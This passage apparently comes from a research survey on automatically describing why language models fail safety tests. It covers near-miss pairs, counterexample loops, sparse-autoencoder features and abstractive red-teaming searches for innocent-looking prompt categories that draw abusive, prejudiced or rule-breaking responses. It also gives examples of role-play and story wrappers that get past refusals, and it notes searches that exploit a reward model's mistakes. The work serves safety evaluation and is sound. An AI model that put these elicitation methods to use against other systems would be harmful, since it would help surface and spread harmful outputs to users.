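Several systems show the language model only failures. This is the simplest design, and in the comparison by Stringham and colleagues it usually recovered known patterns better than D5 did. But it often produces descriptions so broad that they also fit many passes. To correct this, ProbeLLM, IntegrAI and DISCERN show the model examples from outside the group it is describing. Their results come from exam questions, code, images, news and tweets, not safety prompts.

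### Descriptions written from failures alone

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) studied the CLIP text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many image generators of the time worked from this embedding. If two sentences with different meanings have nearly the same embedding, a generator will produce nearly the same picture for both, and at least one picture will be wrong. Their system, MultiMon, searched collections of sentences for such pairs, like "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then received 150 of these pairs at a time, with no pairs that CLIP had distinguished, and listed the kinds of failure they showed.

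GPT-4 listed 14 kinds of failure and wrote 82 new pairs to fit each description. To test the descriptions, the researchers counted how many of these pairs CLIP also encoded nearly alike. The share was 100 percent for negation and 99 percent for quantifiers such as "few" and "many", but only 35 percent for differences in attributes such as colour and size, and 1 percent for words with several meanings. CLIP probably confuses some attributes, but the description covered all of them, and CLIP told apart about two-thirds of the pairs written to fit it.

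The wording of a description matters too. Claude 1.3 attributed the failures to metaphorical and abstract language, whereas GPT-4 had attributed them to words with several meanings. Of the pairs written from Claude 1.3's description, 48 percent succeeded.

Reading the failures still helped a lot. Without any pairs to read, language models came up with only 2 of the 14 kinds of failure, and their descriptions had an average success rate of 29 percent, compared with about 71 percent for GPT-4's full list.

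*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, in which a language model compares each failed response with the correct answer and names the most important problem. The model then goes through these explanations in order, adding each one to an existing issue type or starting a new type. This produces a list of issue types with counts, but the counts cover only failures, so a developer can't tell whether the same issue is just as common among the passes.

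The researchers compared the method with their own notes on 297 failures in tasks such as translation and school mathematics. GPT-4o's explanation matched the human one about two-thirds of the time. Its grouping of the explanations agreed much less with the human grouping, scoring 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can reasonably group the same errors in different ways, but the method sometimes lost useful detail by merging different errors. In a test on pizza orders, the human annotator separated wrong toppings from wrong variables, while the method put both under "Entity Mislabeling".

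Passing examples could have helped GPT-4o avoid one mistake. A Russian question-answering test counted a response as correct if it contained the expected answer word for word. One response failed because it gave a name in English instead of Russian, but GPT-4o blamed the extra information in the response. Extra text can't make a response fail this test, and any passing response with extra text would have shown that.

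Using failures alone leads to broad descriptions because any description that fits a set of failures can be made more general and still fit them all. Only passing examples can show that a description is too broad. Asking for specific descriptions is not enough, since both of these methods did so in their prompts.

### Near-miss pairs

A near-miss pair is a failing prompt and a passing prompt that closely resemble each other. A passing prompt chosen at random may differ from a failing one in topic, length, language and tone, and any of these could explain the different outcome. A near-miss pair has far fewer differences to consider.

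Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, use such pairs to describe a model's weaknesses on exam, reasoning and coding questions. Their system, ProbeLLM, writes new questions as it goes and records which ones the target model answers correctly. It then describes the failures in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the right one and writes a short account of the error.
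2. The system computes an embedding of the question and the error together, and groups failures with similar embeddings. Including the error helps to separate different mistakes on the same topic.
3. In each group, the system picks a few failures near the centre and a few at the edge. For each failure at the edge, it finds the most similar question that the target model got right.
4. A language model reads the central failures and the near-miss pairs, and describes what the group has in common.

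Small groups skip the third step, so their descriptions come from failures alone. The paper doesn't state the minimum size, which is set in its code. For the four target models with reported group sizes, the average group had only 11 to 14 failures, so many groups may have had no pairs. Failures that belong to no group get no description. Among five target models, this happened to 32 to 51 percent of failures.

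Five people rated the descriptions from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.3 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness. The pairs are supposed to prevent descriptions that also fit questions the model answered correctly, but the raters saw only failures, so they couldn't judge whether a description had this fault.

Huang and colleagues argue that without passing examples, a language model can't tell what distinguishes failure from success. This is plausible, but they did not remove the passing examples and compare the descriptions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their experiments varied only the depth of the search, the model that writes the questions and the settings for grouping.

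To use the descriptions with a verifier, an analyst of safety failures would also have to ask for a predicate about the prompt. In one published example, about database design, the target model stores an author's name in the table of books even though it has made a separate table of authors. This describes the model's answers, so nobody can check it on a prompt that the model has not yet answered.

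Safety suites that contain several versions of each request already include near-miss pairs. If a model refuses a plainly worded request but answers the same request inside a role-play, the role-play is the only difference between the two prompts.

Such pairs are sensitive to labelling errors because each depends on two labels. At the error rates assumed earlier for an imperfect judge (20 percent of labelled failures and 5 percent of labelled passes), both labels are right in 0.80 × 0.95 = 76 percent of pairs if the errors are independent, and the rest are misleading. The true share could be lower, since a model probably answers prompts near the edge on some tries and refuses them on others. The proposer needs only a few pairs, so an analyst can collect several responses to each prompt and have a person label them.

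### Revising a description with counterexamples

Another approach is to write a description first and then look for examples that contradict it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system designed to teach people when to rely on an AI. IntegrAI writes and revises descriptions in a loop. A language model describes a group after reading 15 examples from inside it and 5 from outside. The system then finds the outside example whose embedding is most similar to the description and the inside example whose embedding is least similar. It adds both to the lists of examples, and the language model writes a new description.

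In the researchers' illustration, the group contains photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentions the highway, the night and the weather, but not the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what is missing from a picture. The system then finds a photograph outside the group that shows a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description specifies that the highway is clear and uncongested. Passing prompts could help in the same way if the failing prompts all lack something, such as any mention of a victim.

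The first description was about highways, so the city street was not a true counterexample. Embeddings measure how similar two texts are, and a text can resemble a description without fitting it. A verifier that classifies each example as fitting the description or not avoids this problem.

Mozannar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether outside examples help. They took sets of images that all contained one object, such as an apple, and asked for a one-word description based on the captions. The system described the apple images as "fruit" without outside examples and as "apple" with them. The average improvement was small, with the similarity in meaning between the system's word and the right one rising from 65.1 out of 100 without outside examples to 67.0 with five. With further rounds of counterexamples, the score was 66.0 after five rounds and 68.0 after ten. Each figure has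 a standard error of about 3, so the experiment doesn't establish that the outside examples or the extra rounds helped.

In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) used a verifier to find the counterexamples. They studied small text classifiers that sort questions by type (TREC), news articles by topic (AG News) and tweets about Covid by sentiment. Their system groups similar texts and picks the groups where the classifier makes more errors than usual. GPT-3.5 describes each one, and a second model, Mixtral, checks the description against texts inside and outside the group. The system accepts the description if it fits more than 80 percent of the texts inside and less than 20 percent of those outside. Otherwise, GPT-3.5 is given the outside texts that the description wrongly fits, explains what went wrong and writes a new description, for up to five rounds.

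The outside texts come from other groups with the same correct label, whether or not the classifier got them right. The loop therefore separates one kind of text from other kinds, and the final description may still fit many correctly classified texts in the group. In a safety test, the analyst would need to use passing prompts as the outside texts.

The thresholds would need to change as well. Suppose a group contains 30 of the 400 failing prompts in the hypothetical test of 2,000. A description that fits 80 percent of the group and 20 percent of everything else just reaches both thresholds. It fits 24 prompts in the group, 74 other failures and 320 passes. The failure rate among these prompts is 23 percent, barely above the 20 percent for the whole test.

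Menon and Srivastava tested the descriptions indirectly. They had a language model write new training examples to fit each description, then retrained the classifier on them. The table shows the accuracy of DistilBERT, one of the two classifiers, after training on 1,000 of these examples.

| Dataset | Model writing the descriptions | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 83.4% |
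| AG News | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| TREC | GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| TREC | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| Covid tweets | GPT-3.5 | 48.6% | 49.1% |

With GPT-3.5, the refined descriptions also did slightly better when the researchers added only 500 examples, but the advantage over all six comparisons was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With RoBERTa, the other classifier, they did better in three comparisons and worse in three. With GPT-4, most of the gain on AG News disappeared, and on TREC the first descriptions did better than the refined ones. A stronger model may write a good enough description the first time. If so, the loop matters less for current proposers.

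The published examples also suggest that the loop sometimes changed the wording more than the meaning. For one group of news articles, the first description was of articles that "discuss legal and regulatory challenges" in technology, while in the refined version such issues "are debated in various news articles".

The evidence for counterexamples is stronger in tasks where a program can prove that an answer is wrong. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested language models on 65 questions about what a medical device must do in a given situation. After a wrong answer, some models learned only which requirement they had violated, while others also received a specific case that contradicted the answer. Results were 18.5 points better when models received the contradicting case. Such proof is rarely possible for safety failures, because one refused prompt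 doesn't refute the claim that a certain kind of prompt often fails. A proposer therefore needs to see examples of passing prompts that fit a description and to know how many there are.

### What a narrower description costs

In the hypothetical test of 2,000 harmful requests, "sets the request in a story" fits 120 of the 400 failures and 160 of the 1,600 passes. One failure is a request for a scene in which a retired locksmith teaches an apprentice to open a stranger's safe. The model refuses a similar request, in which a burglar opens the safe alone. This passing prompt also fits the description, so the story alone can't explain the difference. The proposer adds that one character teaches another, and keeps adding conditions as it receives more passing prompts.

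| Predicate | Failures that fit | Passes that fit | Coverage | Failure rate | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the request in a story | 120 | 160 | 0.30 | 43% | 0.20 |
| … in which one character teaches another | 90 | 30 | 0.23 | 75% | 0.21 |
| … and the teacher is a retired expert | 40 | 5 | 0.10 | 89% | 0.10 |
| … and the lesson is about locks | 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 100% | 0.02 |

The first revision is a clear improvement. It excludes 130 of the 160 passes and loses 30 of the 120 failures, so the failure rate rises from 43 to 75 percent. Validity hardly changes, because

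change in validity = (passes excluded)/1,600 − (failures lost)/400 = 0.081 − 0.075 = 0.006.

There are four times as many passes as failures, so a revision raises validity only if it excludes more than four passes for each failure it loses. The second revision excludes 25 passes and loses 50 failures, which cuts validity by more than half.

When to stop revising depends on how developers will use the description. To choose new training prompts, they may prefer the broad version, which covers more of the failures. For a filter that blocks requests, they need a narrow version, which they should also test on harmless stories, because the passes in this test are all harmful requests that the model refused. The 30 failures lost in the first revision still need an explanation, so the analyst can return them to the proposer as a new group.

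Repeated narrowing can also add conditions that have nothing to do with failure. Once a description fits only a handful of the prompts the proposer has read, some irrelevant property will often separate the failures from the passes by chance. Adding that property makes the description look flawless. But if half of all prompts have the property, adding it halves the description's coverage of new prompts and leaves the failure rate unchanged.

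Experiments in logic show a similar result. In *INDUCTION* (2026), language models wrote formulas that had to be true of some small structures and not of others. The strongest models' formulas were almost never true of a structure they had to exclude. But among formulas that fit all the examples, those that were longer than necessary were less likely to be right about new ones, by up to 14.6 percentage points depending on the model. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) reports a related problem with patterns for matching text. Counterexamples helped models correct their patterns, but a pattern that passed all the sampled tests could still fail on further ones.

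An analyst who revises descriptions this way needs three separate sets of prompts: one for the proposer to read at the start, one to supply counterexamples, and one for the final check. A passing prompt that has led to a revision can't be used in the final check, because the new description will exclude it whether or not the added condition matters.

The final check will often reject the narrowest descriptions because so few prompts fit them. If the final set contains half of the prompts in the hypothetical test, it will include only about three of the six about retired locksmiths. Even if all three fail, the probability of that happening at the ordinary failure rate of 20 percent is 0.8 percent, ten times the strict cut-off for 60 candidates. The analyst can then go back to the last version that passed the check, or write more prompts of the same kind and see whether they fail too.

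## What do sparse autoencoders add to a language model's reading?

A proposer reads a few dozen prompts at a time and notices what is striking, so it can miss a small difference spread over thousands. In the hypothetical test of 2,000 harmful requests, suppose that 12 percent of the failing prompts and 6 percent of the passing ones mention a deadline. That is 48 of 400 failures and 96 of 1,600 passes, a gap that chance would produce about once in 10,000 tests. In a sample of 25 prompts from each group, the proposer would typically see three deadlines among the failures and one or two among the passes, a difference that is easy to overlook. A verifier could confirm the difference, but only after someone had suggested checking for deadlines.

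A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of candidate properties in advance and indicates which prompts have each one. A program can then count the prompts that have each property, and a language model only has to describe the most promising properties.

### From activations to features

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. They carry a great deal of information about the text, but a single number often has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild the original:

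a = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec.

Here x is the list of activations, a is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ typically sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to bring x̂ close to x while leaving only a few features active at a time, on the assumption that a large collection of texts involves many concepts but any one text involves few. This restriction tends to make individual features specialise, so one might respond to dogs and another to Arabic text. Nobody chooses the features in advance, and a language model labels each one after training by comparing texts that activate it with texts that don't.

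The toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, released in December 2025, uses a 65,536-feature autoencoder from the interpretability company Goodfire. The autoencoder works on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which is used only to read the text. An analyst therefore doesn't need a closed model's activations to study the prompts it failed.

### Ranking features by the difference between groups

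To compare two groups of texts, the toolkit takes five steps:

1. Llama reads every text. A text has a feature if at least one of its tokens activates it.
2. For each feature, a program subtracts the share of texts that have it in one group from the share in the other.
3. The program keeps up to 200 features with the largest gaps, as long as the gap exceeds 3 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new label for each, from ten texts that activate the feature and ten that don't.
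4. Gemini merges overlapping labels into at most ten distinct hypotheses and discards features whose labels don't match the words that activated them.
5. A judge model reads every text and decides whether each hypothesis is true of it. A hypothesis counts as valid if the two groups differ by more than 1 percentage point.

The gap in the second step is the validity formula applied to a feature instead of a predicate, and the judge in the last step is a verifier. However, the researchers ran this check on the same texts they had used to choose the features. With 1,000 responses per model, as in most of their comparisons, a difference of 1 point could easily be due to chance. Held-out prompts are especially important because the program picks from tens of thousands of features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines this kind of search with statistical tests designed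 for large numbers of candidates.

Prompt length could also distort the ranking. A text counts as having a feature if the feature activates on at least one token, so longer texts tend to have more features. If the failing prompts are longer because each request is wrapped in an elaborate attack, many features will be more common among them simply because of their length. Comparing prompts of similar length would reduce this problem.

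### How features compare with direct reading

The researchers first tested the toolkit on differences they already knew. They used film descriptions from different genres and chat responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, such as casual or organised. GPT-5 scored each answer as 1 if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if related and 0 if unrelated. The toolkit's features averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. When GPT-5 read the two groups directly and described the main difference in a sentence, it averaged 0.90 and 0.78. Direct reading was better on genres and about equal on tones, even though the toolkit apparently got credit for the best of its top five features while GPT-5 had one attempt.

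The next experiment had no known answer. The toolkit compared the responses of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in turn, with those of nine other models to find what distinguished them. It also made three comparisons between two groups of responses, such as a model's responses before and after further training. For the direct method, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the responses to each prompt and then summarised or clustered the differences.

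Features did better than direct reading in the comparisons with nine other models. More of the hypotheses based on features passed the judge's check, and together they covered more of the responses. Using features took 3.5 million tokens, against 25 to 28 million for direct reading, partly because the toolkit could reuse its work on each model. In the comparisons between two groups, using features took roughly half as many tokens as direct reading, but the hypotheses passed about equally often and covered about as many responses or slightly fewer. Comparing failing with passing prompts also involves two groups, so the two-group results are the better guide to how much features would help.

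The best evidence that features can reveal a faint pattern comes from a related task, finding two properties that occur together. The researchers hid ten artificial texts, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

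This works only if the autoencoder has a feature for the pattern. A smaller autoencoder, with about 16,000 features and a 2-billion-parameter reader, recovered none of the combinations, and none of its labels mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic". More of the features needed for safety prompts may be missing, because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features" from its autoencoder. The researchers suggest that this may be why about 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label.

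Features also capture some properties much better than others. The researchers compared them with ordinary embeddings in searches for texts with a stated property, and measured average precision, which is 1 when all the right texts come first. Features scored 0.81 on chat prompts that mix languages, against 0.24 for embeddings. But they scored 0.11 against 0.72 on prompts that ask for a fictional story, and 0.06 against 0.44 on sexually explicit passages in general text. These are among the most extreme results in each direction, but stories and sexual content are both common in safety tests.

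None of these experiments used a safety test. One published example shows the model LLaVA-Next declining a sexual role-play and then adding a stray sentence beginning with "nobody", but the researchers included it to illustrate the stray sentence rather than the refusal.

### Selecting features that predict a label

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a system for finding features that predict a label, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. In a safety test, the label would be 1 for a failing prompt and 0 for a passing one.

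HypotheSAEs trains a small autoencoder on embeddings of the texts, with between 32 and 4,096 features depending on the dataset. It then fits a regression that predicts the label from all the features, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the system adjusts its strength until the desired number of features remains, usually 20. The regression tends to drop duplicate features, whereas a simple ranking by difference would keep them. GPT-4o then writes three candidate descriptions of each remaining feature, and the system keeps the one that best separates texts that activate the feature strongly from texts that activate it weakly.

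The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam, from *Explaining Datasets in Words*, fits several predicates at once. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples, so it is the closest to direct reading.

In three tests, the label depended on whether a Wikipedia article or congressional bill belonged to one of several chosen topics. The match in the table, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the texts that fit each description overlap with those in the corresponding topic. Three other tests used clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of congressional speakers as labels. For these, the researchers counted how many of each method's 60 descriptions helped predict the label on held-out texts after accounting for the other descriptions.

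| Method | Average match with known topics | Significant descriptions, out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.57 | 45 | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 0.51 | 23 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 0.21 | 24 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.17 | 20 | $11.02 |

The gap between HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC may reflect a difference in models as well as what features add, because HypoGeniC wrote its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that labelled the features. HypoGeniC still predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, though partly with descriptions that restate a low rating, like "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". On known topics, clustering came close to HypotheSAEs with much less compute.

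Later work gives stronger evidence on faint differences. Xu and colleagues outperformed a prompted proposer on rare topics using a calculation that extends HypotheSAEs.

Small safety tests may not contain enough prompts to train a good autoencoder. When Movva and colleagues traced where their system lost predictive power on headlines, they found that the largest loss came from replacing the embeddings with features. This lowered the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.08. A larger autoencoder did not help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines, which is still far more than the prompts in a 2,000-prompt safety test. Training an autoencoder doesn't require pass or fail labels, though, so an analyst could add prompts from other sources or use a ready-made autoencoder, as the toolkit does.

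None of these tests applied HypotheSAEs to refusals or harmful requests. In the closest application, to human ratings of chat responses, features showed that raters often preferred toxic responses. This finding is about raters' choices and does not identify which prompts made a model fail.

### Where one model predicts text better than another

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the kinds of text on which one model outperforms another, as measured by the probability each model gives to the actual next word.

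For each word, BehaviorBox combines an embedding of the word in its context (768 numbers) with the probabilities from the two models. Two probabilities could have little influence beside 768 other numbers, so the researchers scaled them up to make up 70 percent of the input's total magnitude. This makes the 3,000-feature autoencoder group words by the models' performance as well as by meaning. The system collects up to 50 words that most strongly activate each feature and keeps the feature if the median gap between the models is large enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the groups.

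The researchers ran this on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text. They found that larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular, and that chat models were better at features of dialogue. They also found differences between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size, whose average performance was nearly identical.

The evidence is mostly qualitative. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the groups by inspection, corrected some of Claude's labels by hand and discarded groups that made no sense. They used no safety prompts, and the method would be harder to apply there because a safety test usually gives one pass or fail label per prompt, rather than a probability from each model for every word. Performance also helps shape the features, so a safety analyst would need to check the descriptions on prompts that weren't used to train the autoencoder.

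### Finding concepts and detecting them

Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers trained on autoencoder features with standard classifiers trained on the original activations. With plenty of data, the feature-based classifier scored best in validation on only 14 tasks, and adding it to the methods to choose from slightly lowered average test performance. Adding it brought no average improvement when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In eight tests on texts that differed from the training texts, for example in language, the feature-based classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

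Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such results are weak evidence about how useful autoencoders are for discovery. In a detection task, the researcher names the concept in advance, and features contain less information for recognising it than the activations do, because they reconstruct the activations imperfectly. When the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, as in a discovery task, the autoencoder is useful because it provides a list to search. An unreliable feature does less harm there, because once it has suggested a concept, a language model can check the texts for that concept directly.

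This argument comes from the developers of HypotheSAEs, but it fits most of the evidence. It suggests that a safety analysis can use features to generate descriptions but should leave checking them to a language model that reads the prompts, because checking is a detection task.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on tasks closer to discovery, and their results make the distinction less clear than Peng and colleagues suggest. Autoencoder features initially seemed useful for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. An analyst should therefore try a simpler method, such as topic clustering, before concluding that an autoencoder is needed.

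### How a wrong label becomes a false description

A feature can be much more common among failing prompts and still lead to a false description if its label is wrong. Suppose a feature responds to requests for numbered steps, but most of the ten examples shown to the labelling model are recipes, so the model labels the feature "asks about cooking". The analyst then reports that the target model fails on questions about cooking, when the real difference is that failing prompts request numbered steps more often.

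Such errors occur in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists features that respond strongly to harmful requests, but the automatic labels of two of them refer to music artists and health-conscious drinks.

Movva and colleagues wrote ten labels for each of 20 features from restaurant reviews to measure how much the choice of label matters. For 17 features, the label that best matched the activations predicted ratings better than the worst-matching one. For one feature, the best-matching label, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while the worst-matching label, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint, explained 0.3 percent.

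They also proved a limit on how much a label can lose. Let S(Z) be the absolute difference in failure rate between prompts with and without a feature Z, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for the label Ẑ. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − m) / n,

where m is the smaller of two shares: the share of prompts fitting the label that activate the feature, and the share of prompts activating the feature that fit the label. The number n is the share of prompts that lack the feature or the share that don't fit the label, whichever is smaller.

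Suppose a feature is active on 200 of the 2,000 hypothetical prompts, and 100 of these fail, compared with 300 of the other 1,800. The difference in failure rates, S(Z), is then 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33. If both shares are 0.9, the difference for the label can be smaller than this by at most 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so it must be at least 0.22. If both are 0.6, it can be smaller by up to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, which is more than 0.33, so the label may be unrelated to failure.

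A verifier that checks the description "asks about cooking" on held-out prompts will usually reject it. But the analyst may then discard the feature too, and lose the real finding about numbered steps. When a description fails this check, the analyst should look at more of the prompts that activate the feature and try another label before discarding the feature.

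## How are descriptions found when new prompts can be tested?

The methods described so far start from a finished test, so they can describe only the failures in it. When few prompts fit a description, as with the six about retired locksmiths, the final check also has little data. An analyst who can still query the target model can get around both limits. A language model can write 100 new stories about retired locksmiths, and if the target model fails on 60 of them, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 50 to 69 percent. The analyst can then change the description, write prompts that fit the new version, and see whether the rate goes up.

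A search that writes its own prompts measures the failure rate of prompts that fit a description, whereas validity compares how common the description is among failing and passing prompts. To work out coverage from the failure rate, the analyst would also need to know how often users send prompts that fit the description.

Two systems from February 2026, abstractive red-teaming by Rahn and colleagues and SURF by Murray and colleagues, work this way. The two teams share an author, and SURF borrows the idea of building prompts from attributes.

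### What abstractive red-teaming needs

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Rahn and colleagues argue that existing methods miss the failures that matter most to ordinary users. A fixed test has too few prompts to catch a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Automated attacks can find rare failures, but they tune a single prompt that no user is likely to type. Abstractive red-teaming instead searches for categories of prompts, each defined by attributes such as "The query is in Chinese."

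The search uses a category generator, which writes categories of prompts typical of public chats, and a query generator, which writes a prompt that fits a given category in the style of a real user. To train them, the researchers collected 1.4 million opening messages from public chat datasets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each message, covering its content, tone and format. The researchers combined these into categories of one to four attributes and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the pairs of messages and categories.

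A reward model does the judging. The rules come from 12 principles that Anthropic had published for Claude. Some are safety rules, such as not supporting illegal behaviour or torture, while others tell the model not to be sexist or not to imply that it has a childhood or a body. Each principle has its own reward model, which gives every pair of a prompt and a response a score r, with higher scores for worse violations. For the training data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote responses of varying quality and GPT-4.1-Mini picked the worse of two pairs. Training then fits the scores so that

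probability that pair 1 is the worse one = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)).

With a gap of 2 points, GPT-4.1-Mini would therefore be expected to pick the higher-scoring pair about 88 percent of the time. The scores have no natural zero, and scores for different principles can't be compared. The search also exploits the judge's mistakes, since a harmless response with a high score counts as a success.

The easiest way to get a sexist response is to ask for one, which teaches developers little about ordinary use. A fourth model, the filter, therefore scores how innocent each prompt x is. If that score f(x) is below a threshold τ, the system ignores the response y and gives the lowest possible reward:

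reward = r(x, y) if f(x) ≥ τ, and r_min otherwise.

A high threshold rules out the openly malicious prompts that a low one allows, so the search has to find innocent prompts that still produce bad responses.

To score a category, the system writes 16 prompts that fit it, collects one response to each and averages the 16 rewards.

### Query-Category Iteration, step by step

Rahn and colleagues present two search methods. In Query-Category Iteration, a language model acts as the proposer:

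1. The category generator writes 240 random categories. The query generator writes one prompt for each, the target model responds, and the reward model scores the responses.
2. The system keeps a pool of the five highest-scoring prompts, with their responses and scores.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the pool and writes five attributes that the prompts have in common. Together these form the new category, which the system scores on 16 prompts.
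4. The system tests parts of this category. It draws 40 random subsets with one attribute, 40 with two, and so on up to 40 with all five, and adds 40 new random categories. This gives another 240 prompts.
5. New prompts replace those in the pool that they outscore, and the search returns to step 3.

The result depends heavily on the random start, so the researchers run 15 searches in parallel and take the best category from all of them.

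Step 4 shows which attributes matter. Suppose the current category has the attributes "in Chinese", "about family roles", "asks for a list", "polite" and "short", and the target model fails only when a prompt is both in Chinese and about family roles. On average, 80 of the 240 prompts will come from subsets that contain both attributes, and 60 of those 80 will come from subsets that also contain "polite". If the five prompts in the next pool are a random draw from the 80, all five will be in Chinese and about family roles, but there is a 76 percent chance that at least one came from a subset without "polite", which would give Claude evidence that politeness isn't necessary for failure.

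Claude can still keep an irrelevant attribute, because it has to write five attributes even if only two matter, and its instructions ask for properties of the majority or the best of the prompts. In the example, three or four of the five prompts will typically come from subsets that contain "polite". The system also discards most of its results in step 4. A program could use all 240 results to compare the average score with and without each attribute, but Claude sees only the top five. It never sees, for instance, the Chinese prompts on other topics that the model handled well.

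### What replaces the passing prompts

Query-Category Iteration shows the proposer, Claude, the highest-scoring prompts without a matched set of passes, and instructs it to ignore the rest of the pool if there is a sharp gap in scores. This resembles the failures-only method that Stringham and colleagues tested, but Query-Category Iteration then tests every proposed category with new prompts. A category so broad that most of its prompts pass will have a low average score.

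The score is much worse at excluding accidental attributes such as "polite", which narrow a category without lowering its average. Several of the published categories include a request for a numbered list. Such requests may make violations more likely, since a list of 50 items gives a model 50 chances to include a bad one, or many of the public prompts may simply ask for lists. The score can't distinguish these explanations, but tests that change one attribute at a time can.

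The instructions also forbid attributes that describe what a prompt lacks. If a model fails because a request doesn't mention a victim, the search may find such prompts, but Claude is not allowed to describe them by that omission.

Rahn and colleagues tested the attributes of a few categories after the search had finished. Prompts in one category led Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe migrants as a problem in 29.2 percent of responses. These prompts are in Russian, ask for the disadvantages of Paris, ask for arguments based on tourists' complaints, and specify the number of points. The researchers then replaced one attribute at a time with five alternatives, such as Ukrainian for Russian or Rome for Paris, and all 20 replacements lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the original combination matters for this behaviour. But the researchers defined the behaviour to match what the original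 category produced, so a response about Tokyo that expressed a different prejudice would not have counted.

The other test uses a category of prompts that ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a short essay. Its five attributes are the Chinese language, the Spring Festival as the topic, a set length, a casual style and concise instructions. The model often responds with fond memories of a childhood in China, which breaks the rule against implying a life history. The researchers removed the attributes one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the failure rate least. They removed the concise instructions first and the set length second, and the topic was the last one left. An analyst could use the results to shorten the category, knowing how much each removal lowers the failure rate. It is debatable whether these essays are failures, because someone who asks for a casual essay about a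 holiday may well want it in the first person.

### Category-Level RL

The other search method, Category-Level RL, trains the category generator with reinforcement learning. The generator writes categories in pairs, and the system scores both. Training then makes the higher-scoring category more likely and the other less likely. Over many rounds, the generator moves from typical categories to ones that produce violations. The query generator stays fixed, which helps keep the prompts realistic.

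During training, a category's reward is the highest score among its prompts rather than the average. The researchers found that this produced categories with higher average scores.

This method tends to add attributes as the reward rises. Its best category for making GPT-4.1-Mini abusive had more than ten, including Spanish profanity and an explicit instruction to be rude. In the same test, Query-Category Iteration, which can use only five attributes, found prompts written in the style of the forum 4chan that ask for harsh insults. The longer category produced abuse more reliably, but fewer real prompts would fit it, which weakens the original argument for searching over categories.

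### How much better than random sampling?

The researchers applied their methods to seven models and 12 principles. They scored Llama 3.1 8B on all 12, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1-Mini on four. The three Claude models appear only in the examples.

The baseline, random sampling, draws categories from the untrained generator and keeps the best one. Rahn and colleagues compare this to simulating a deployment. Each method could send up to 102,400 prompts to the target model, enough for random sampling to try 6,400 categories at 16 prompts each. The table shows the best category's score, averaged over three runs, first for Llama and then for GPT-4.1-Mini.

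| Principle | Random sampling | Query-Category Iteration | Category-Level RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 2.87 / 1.46 | 10.9 / 10.1 | 11.7 / 10.9 |
| Abuse | 0.38 / −1.06 | 6.55 / 3.26 | 9.80 / 7.75 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 / −1.63 | 1.58 / 2.13 | 3.21 / 2.40 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 / −1.71 | 5.32 / 2.82 | 4.84 / 2.57 |

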